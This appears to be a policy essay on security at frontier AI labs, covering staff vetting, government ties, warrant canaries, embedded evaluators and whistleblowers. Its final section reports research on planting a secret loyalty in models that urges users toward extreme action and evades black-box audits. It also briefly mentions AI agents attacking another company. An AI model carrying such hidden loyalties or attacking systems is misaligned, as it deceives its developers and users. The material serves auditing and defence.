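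On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. So for four days foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable 5, the public model, but not Mythos 5, which Anthropic had held back from the public. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, explicitly covered deemed exports, so foreign staff no longer needed a licence for either model.

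The withdrawal applied only to these two models, and the government could send a similar letter about another lab's next model. The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models and dropped the idea after companies objected. A control plan would have helped Anthropic comply more precisely, because the company would already have known which employees were foreign persons and what they could use, but those employees would still have lost access.

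### The case for stricter checks

Chinese intelligence can put pressure on people through their families, and some supporters of stricter vetting think China's National Intelligence Law leaves Chinese citizens no way to refuse. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, cites the law's demand for cooperation and warns of a "tremendous insider threat" from unvetted foreign nationals. He assumes that a lab is only as secure as its least trustworthy researcher.

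The danger to relatives is real, but citizenship is a crude measure of it. The law gives Beijing little hold over a Chinese citizen in San Francisco who never goes back and has no family or property in China, while an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may be much easier to threaten. The danger is a reason to ask all staff in sensitive posts about their circumstances, and to offer help to anyone who reports a threat.

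Employers also have few ways to discover hidden ties. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) points out that no law requires a new employee to reveal a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. He adds that some Chinese talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, while the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year. The bonuses may tempt a lab's senior engineers less than engineers elsewhere, since OpenAI gave Abdulrahman Alfozan $2.2 million in equity when he joined. They could still attract a contractor or junior employee.

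Growth makes the problem worse. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has since grown to several thousand. If a lab grew from 770 people to 5,000 in three years, at least 84 per cent of its staff would have joined during that time. Few colleagues would know these newer staff well enough to notice a change in their behaviour, and managers hurrying to fill posts have little reason to welcome slower checks.

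Mahmood also cites Ding's case, but wrongly describes it as a conviction for collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers. Ding's undisclosed company in China is still a good example of something a lab would want to find.

### What labs would lose

A ban on foreigners would remove a large part of the American AI workforce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated in another country, Just Security reports. Many of them have since become citizens, so a ban would not remove them all.

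Estimates of the Chinese share are less reliable. Just Security and Mahmood both cite MacroPolo, a research group, for the figure that 38 per cent of researchers took their first degree in China. Just Security applies it to authors at leading AI conferences, and Mahmood to top researchers at American companies. Mahmood infers that those with Chinese first degrees are probably Chinese nationals, but a degree doesn't establish nationality. No frontier lab has published its own figure.

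Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" because researchers rejected by the United States would work elsewhere, and some would strengthen Chinese labs. He accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields. The Federation of American Scientists argues similarly that a scientist refused a research grant on security grounds still has the idea, and now has a reason to look for another backer. The extreme example is Qian Xuesen, who developed missiles for China after the United States deported him, though nobody can say how many rejected AI researchers would go to work for China.

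Excluding people with Chinese ties would also remove some who might expose spying. Lyons proposes rewards or immigration benefits for members of talent programmes and employees of front companies who come forward. These people are likely to have Chinese ties themselves, and they would have less reason to trust a government that treated everyone with such ties as a suspect.

### The China Initiative

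The Justice Department has already tried a campaign organised around one country, the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to fight economic espionage. The department never published a complete list of cases, so journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021. They found 77 cases against about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then.

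That conviction rate can mislead because many defendants were outside the United States and had never appeared in court, so their cases were unresolved. The initiative also caught serious spies. In 2021, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had recruited people inside aviation companies.

A stronger criticism concerns the choice of charges. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", usually involving an academic accused of failing to disclose a Chinese position or grant. Several of these prosecutions failed. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest.

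When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no prosecutions driven by bias. But he accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception that prosecutors held people with ties to China to a different standard. In a 2021–22 survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country.

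Labs that look for undisclosed affiliations could repeat this mistake. A hidden tie is a good reason to ask the person about it, and sometimes to move them off sensitive work while waiting for the answer. The initiative's record suggests that in many cases the explanation will be an honorary post, a badly worded form or a second income the person wanted to hide from an employer.

### Spies who were citizens

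Many convicted spies were citizens of the country they betrayed. David Greenglass, Ames, Hanssen and Ahmad Abouammo were all Americans. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt who sold secrets to China after a recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn. A jury convicted him in 2018.

Even thefts from companies on China's behalf do not always involve Chinese staff. Lyons's first example is American Superconductor. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese state-backed customer, recruited one of the company's employees, a Serbian engineer working in Austria, to hand over its software. American Superconductor then lost over a billion dollars in market value.

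These cases show that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty, but they don't show that foreigners pose the same risk as citizens. Most government posts with access to secrets are open only to citizens, so the spies who held them were bound to be citizens. In a broader count, Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports immigration, identified 1,485 people who had spied in the United States for governments or companies between 1990 and 2019. About 60 per cent were foreign-born and 39 per cent were native-born Americans. The foreign-born share was well above that of the general population, though it partly reflects where investigators looked.

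Nationality may therefore provide some information about who is an agent. To see how much a lab gains by using it, suppose that 500 of its 5,000 staff are Chinese nationals and that 1 in 1,000 of them is an agent, ten times the rate of 1 in 10,000 among everyone else. These rates are invented.

| Policy | Staff dismissed | Chance of an agent in the lab | Chance that an agent can copy the weights |
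|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can reach the weights | 0 | 61% | 61% |
| Replace all Chinese nationals with other staff | 500 | 39% | 39% |
| Keep everyone, but let only 50 people reach the weights | 0 | 61% | 1% |

The second policy would dismiss 500 people, at least 499 of whom would probably be loyal, and the lab would still have a substantial chance of containing an agent. An intelligence service could adapt by recruiting more citizens, which would make the 39 per cent estimate too low. The third policy dismisses no one and protects the weights far better, even if a service concentrates on the 50 people and makes an agent among them ten times as likely. This comparison assumes that the 50 have the same mix of nationalities as the whole lab. The third policy does not protect ideas that the other 4,950 can discuss.

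Another gap is that American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding was a permanent resident when he copied Google's documents, so an order like the June letter would probably not have applied to him. A rule that covered permanent residents would affect many people who have lived in the country for years, and would be harder to reconcile with American laws against hiring discrimination.

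### What the home government would learn

A lab cannot know as much about foreign spies as an intelligence agency does, so Memorandum 11 offers companies help with vetting. An agency might know that a candidate's former employer is a front company, or that a foreign intelligence officer has met them.

But the agency would also learn a lot about the lab's staff. The guidelines Just Security suggests for the most sensitive roles cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial weakness. To apply them, investigators need to know who has debts, whose parents live abroad and who has something to hide. An agency that wanted a source inside the lab would look for the same information. Foreign intelligence services would also want these files, and they have stolen such records from the American government before.

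Just Security's proposal to keep sensitive information with the government would help protect employees' privacy by limiting what the lab learns about them. It would also make the government's recommendations hard to question. If officials advised against giving a researcher access, neither she nor her manager could examine the evidence. The lab could ignore the advice, but its executives would take the blame if she later stole something. Most would probably follow it, which would give the government something close to a veto.

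The government has used this kind of power against someone who disagreed with it. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance after a hearing that examined his old communist associations and his advice on the bomb. In 2022, 55 years after he died, the Energy Department cancelled that decision because the process had been unfair.

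A lab could face a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court for much of 2026. If the government had also controlled who could work on Anthropic's best models, the company would have had to wonder whether an approval was delayed because of a real concern about the employee or because of the dispute. Employees might have wondered too, and one waiting for a decision would find it hard to refuse an official's friendly request to talk about work.

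An independent appeal would reduce this leverage, as long as the person deciding it could see the evidence and did not answer to the agency that had collected it. Labs can also rely more on controls that apply to all staff, citizens and foreigners alike, such as a rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights. That rule does not require anyone to keep files on individual staff.

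## What outsiders can check about a lab's independence

Vetting helps a lab learn about its staff, but users, investors and foreign governments want to know about the lab itself, including whether its own government has hidden influence over it. The claim that a lab is "independent of government" is too vague to test, because every lab obeys laws and many sell to public agencies. It combines at least five narrower claims, and different people hold the evidence for each. The table describes an American lab.

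| Claim | Evidence that would exist | Who holds it | May they publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency secretly owns or funds the lab | Share registers, accounts, contracts | The lab, its banks and its auditors | Mostly, but not classified contracts |
| The lab has received no secret legal orders | The orders and the lab's replies | The lab's lawyers, the agency, sometimes a court | Only as broad ranges |
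| No one on the staff has a hidden tie to an agency | Agency personnel and payment records | The agency, perhaps one official at the lab | Rarely |
| Agencies do not secretly steer its decisions | Messages, diaries, people's memories | Executives and officials | Often, but they have little reason to |
| Its models do not secretly serve anyone | Weights, training data, training records | The lab | Yes, at some risk to its trade secrets |

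### Owners, staff and decisions

Ownership is easiest to check at a listed company. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic had submitted its draft prospectus to the regulator confidentially. American rules required it to publish the document before selling shares. A listed company must also publish audited accounts, and anyone who holds more than 5 per cent of its voting shares generally must disclose the stake. These rules would make a secret purchase like that of Crypto AG much harder. But a small stake held through a fund, or an agency's payment recorded as ordinary sales, could still go undetected.

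Listed companies must by law keep accurate books, but this duty also has an exception for national security. The head of an agency, acting under presidential authority, can excuse a company from it by written directive while the company cooperates on a national security matter. President Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence this authority in 2006. The intelligence committees of Congress receive a yearly summary of these directives, but shareholders do not.

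An outsider can read about most employees' careers online, but a hidden tie to an intelligence agency would appear only in that agency's files. A 1982 law makes it a crime for people with access to classified information to expose informants for the FBI's counterintelligence branch or certain covert officers. If the FBI told a lab's security chief about an informant on the staff, the law might therefore forbid the chief to tell the lab's board.

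Evidence of influence is spread across private messages and conversations that outsiders usually cannot demand to see, but a lawsuit can give them access. The Socialist Workers Party got its best evidence against the FBI by suing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control over AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though that case isn't about government ties. In a case about intelligence work, the federal government could ask the court to exclude state secrets.

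### Secret orders and transparency reports

Without a judge's approval, the FBI can issue a national security letter requiring a communications company to hand over basic records about a customer, such as name, address and length of service, but not the content of messages. The FBI can forbid the company to reveal that the letter exists by certifying that disclosure could harm national security, an investigation or someone's safety. The company may still tell its lawyers and the staff it needs to comply, and it can make the government defend the ban in court. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not speak freely about it until 2015.

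Directives under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can compel a company to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the general rules for this collection but does not approve each target. The government could probably issue such a directive to a lab that stores people's conversations with a chatbot.

These orders give an agency data about a lab's users, not a person inside the lab or a say in its decisions. Any company with hundreds of millions of users is likely to receive some. A company's silence about them doesn't show that it complied willingly. Yahoo fought a directive in 2007, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Outsiders had no way to know that Yahoo had resisted until 2013, when the public learned it was the company involved.

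A 2015 law lets companies publish how many national security orders they receive, but only in ranges. The narrowest ranges are 100 wide, and a company that uses them can publish only one yearly total for all types of order, after a delay of at least a year. The lowest of these ranges is 0 to 99, so a lab that received 99 orders would publish the same figure as one that received none. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers. It lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

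### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is an attempt to get around these limits. A company regularly publishes a statement that it has never received a secret order. If it receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. The idea relies on American courts, which have often let the government forbid speech about secret investigations but are much more reluctant to let it force anyone to say something false.

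Reddit included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one. When users asked why, its chief executive answered, "I've been advised not to say anything one way or the other." That was probably as clear a signal as a canary can give, but it didn't reveal what kind of order Reddit had received, or how many.

No American court has publicly decided whether removing a warrant canary breaks a secrecy order, or whether a judge could make a company keep publishing a false one. Other countries have been stricter. In 2015, Australia made it a crime to disclose whether a certain type of warrant for journalists' data exists, which rules out a canary about those warrants.

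Canaries can also give false alarms. Riseup, an email service popular with activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and many users feared that the government had compromised the whole service. In February 2017, Riseup explained that it had received two sealed warrants in ordinary extortion cases. A canary also works only once, because a company that has received an order can never again truthfully say it has received none. Large labs have probably already received one. A small lab with few users could still publish a canary, but it would not reveal an informal request by telephone, a contract or an agent on the staff, because none of these needs a legal order.

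### What a denial is worth

A lab with a hidden tie can deny it, so a denial may be only weak evidence of independence. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10 per cent chance that a lab has such a tie. Among 1,000 such labs, 100 would have a tie and 900 would not. If all 900 independent labs deny having one, and 95 of the other 100 also deny it while five decline to comment, then 95 of the 995 denials are false. A denial would therefore lower the outsider's estimate only from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

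A lab's denial barely matters, because independent and compromised labs would both issue one. Crypto's chief executive denied on television what he knew to be true. A denial can also be accurate but misleading. When newspapers revealed the NSA's PRISM programme in 2013, several technology companies said they had never heard of it and that they gave no agency direct access to their servers. The NSA had probably never told them its internal name for the programme, but they had been handing over data under legal directives.

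A disclosure is more informative if a lab with a hidden tie to an intelligence agency would find it hard to make. Suppose 1,000 labs, 100 of them with a hidden tie, are asked to let auditors read their contracts, payments and correspondence with agencies, question staff in private and publish what they find. Of the 900 independent labs, 720 agree and pass, while 180 refuse to protect trade secrets. Of the 100 with a hidden tie, 90 refuse and 10 manage to pass. A lab that passes then has a 10 in 730 chance of a hidden tie, or about 1.4 per cent. A lab that refuses has a 90 in 270 chance, or about 33 per cent, so most labs that refuse are independent.

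All these figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that the audit can find the tie. Suppose half of the 100 hidden ties are informal channels that leave no documents, and that labs with those ties pass as often as independent ones. Then 45 of the 100 pass instead of 10, and the chance that a lab with a clean audit has a hidden tie is about 6 per cent. A clean audit still changes the estimate much more than a denial does.

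### Embedded evaluators

The nearest thing to such an audit is a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested in September that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that they could check a company's real practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

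Anthropic began an arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

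Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The first two exclusions may do little harm to a safety assessment, but they could rule out much of what someone investigating government ties would need. A secret order goes to the lab's lawyers, whose advice about it is privileged, and the data of an intelligence agency that uses Claude is customer data.

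OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

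None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. These limits would defeat an inquiry into hidden ties. Michael Wood, who exposed the CIA's funding of the National Student Association, is the kind of employee management would not have approved in advance.

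Time also limits what outsiders can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Three outside researchers spent six days on site and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Reviewing years of correspondence with officials would present the same problem, and the important message might be vague enough that only an experienced reader would notice it.

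Outside reviewers do sometimes contradict a lab that cooperates with them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey about the use of Anthropic's models. But voluntary access gives evaluators a reason to be careful. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should learn. According to a footnote that a reader pointed out in a comment below the report, companies could leave the process silently. An honest lab would lose little by publicly promising to announce any withdrawal, and if it dropped that promise, outsiders could interpret the change more easily than the end of a warrant canary.

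### Who vets the evaluators

At present the labs mostly choose their own reviewers, and OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones. The labs worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one lab from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, and it applies to states too, because a small outside team with an employee's access is an obvious target for recruitment. But an employee who sits in on every interview would also hear what each colleague tells the evaluators.

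Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Other financial ties are harder to avoid. Anthropic pays for the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

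Government funding would make evaluators less dependent on the lab, but it would be a poor way to fund tests of whether the lab is independent of that government. Some of the most capable testers have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. This is good evidence of the centre's skill, but a foreign customer who feared a secret arrangement between OpenAI and Washington would learn little from its approval. Accenture, which has government customers, would have a milder conflict.

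To assess a lab's ties to its government, evaluators would have to see its contracts with agencies, payments from them, records of meetings with officials, and any notice that an agency officer has joined the staff. They would also need private interviews with the people who handle security, legal orders and government sales. Some of this material would be classified, so the government would decide who could read it and could stop them from publishing what they found. Evaluators would need clearances to see the most important files, which would make them dependent on the agencies they were examining.

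Congressional committees and inspectors general have better access than private evaluators. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry into Crypto AG succeeded largely because it could read the intelligence service's files, which no auditor at the company could have done. A private evaluator could still give a useful partial answer, such as that it found no undisclosed payments but could not examine classified work.

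No lab has yet asked for an examination of this kind. In an accord signed at the White House in September, AI companies promised an independent outside auditor or evaluator for safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, which The Decoder lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, he proposed legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Neither the four areas nor the new proposal's five principles include ties to the government.

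### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may notice things that auditors cannot ask about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for handling serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. But a secret, lawful arrangement with an intelligence agency would probably be neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, which would not help if the arrangement was legal.

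These laws also mainly protect reports to officials or managers, who may already know about the tie. Someone who learned of it through classified work could report it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but might go to prison for telling a newspaper.

Employees may be reluctant to speak even about unclassified matters. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If staff are afraid to speak, evaluators can learn very little from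 their silence.

### Tests for hidden loyalties in models

A model could serve a state even if nobody at the lab knew about it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "secret loyalty" for a model trained to covertly advance an attacker's interests. In the most sophisticated form, the model would look for opportunities by itself, without needing a trigger phrase. They think current models are not capable enough for that, but that simpler hidden behaviours are already feasible. An insider, a foreign service, or a lab's own leaders acting at a government's request could plant such behaviours.

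Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors would notice a model's secret loyalty. They altered three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese open model, to favour one politician. When a user already showed extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to take extreme action on his behalf. They did this in about 70 per cent of such cases and almost never in others, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

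The audits used only conversations and other text the models produced, not their internal workings. Five standard methods, each tried 30 times per model, found nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor knew which situations would bring it out. When the auditor knew whom the model served, the best result came from asking one of the models about the loyalty, which revealed it in 17 per cent of attempts. Someone worried about a lab's home government already has a suspect, so this last condition is the closest to their position, but any one attempt would still be likely to miss the loyalty.

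Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying each one was. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one in three of the worst-rated were. But a real attacker might need far less material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic finding that 250 documents can plant a simple trigger in models of various sizes. If those 250 were hidden among ten million documents, a random sample of 100 would include one only about once in 400 tries. A lab could screen every document and accept many false alarms, but outsiders seldom get the data.

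These experiments used small models and few attempts, and a state could put more work into hiding a loyalty. Auditors could also do better if a lab let them examine a model's internal workings, which Lamerton and Roger did not try. *AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with various hidden behaviours, offers mixed evidence on this. An automated investigator did best with tools for only questioning the model, although tools for examining its internal workings sometimes helped. Success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the model, which an auditor of a real lab would not know.

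Even a perfect test would apply only to the model the auditor received. A lab could publish a digital fingerprint of that model's weights, but someone would still have to check that the lab's servers were running that model. Banerjee and Aarne want the American intelligence agencies to test how well labs protect their systems against such tampering. The agencies have the skill to do this, but a customer who fears that they planted the loyalty would have no reason to accept their result.
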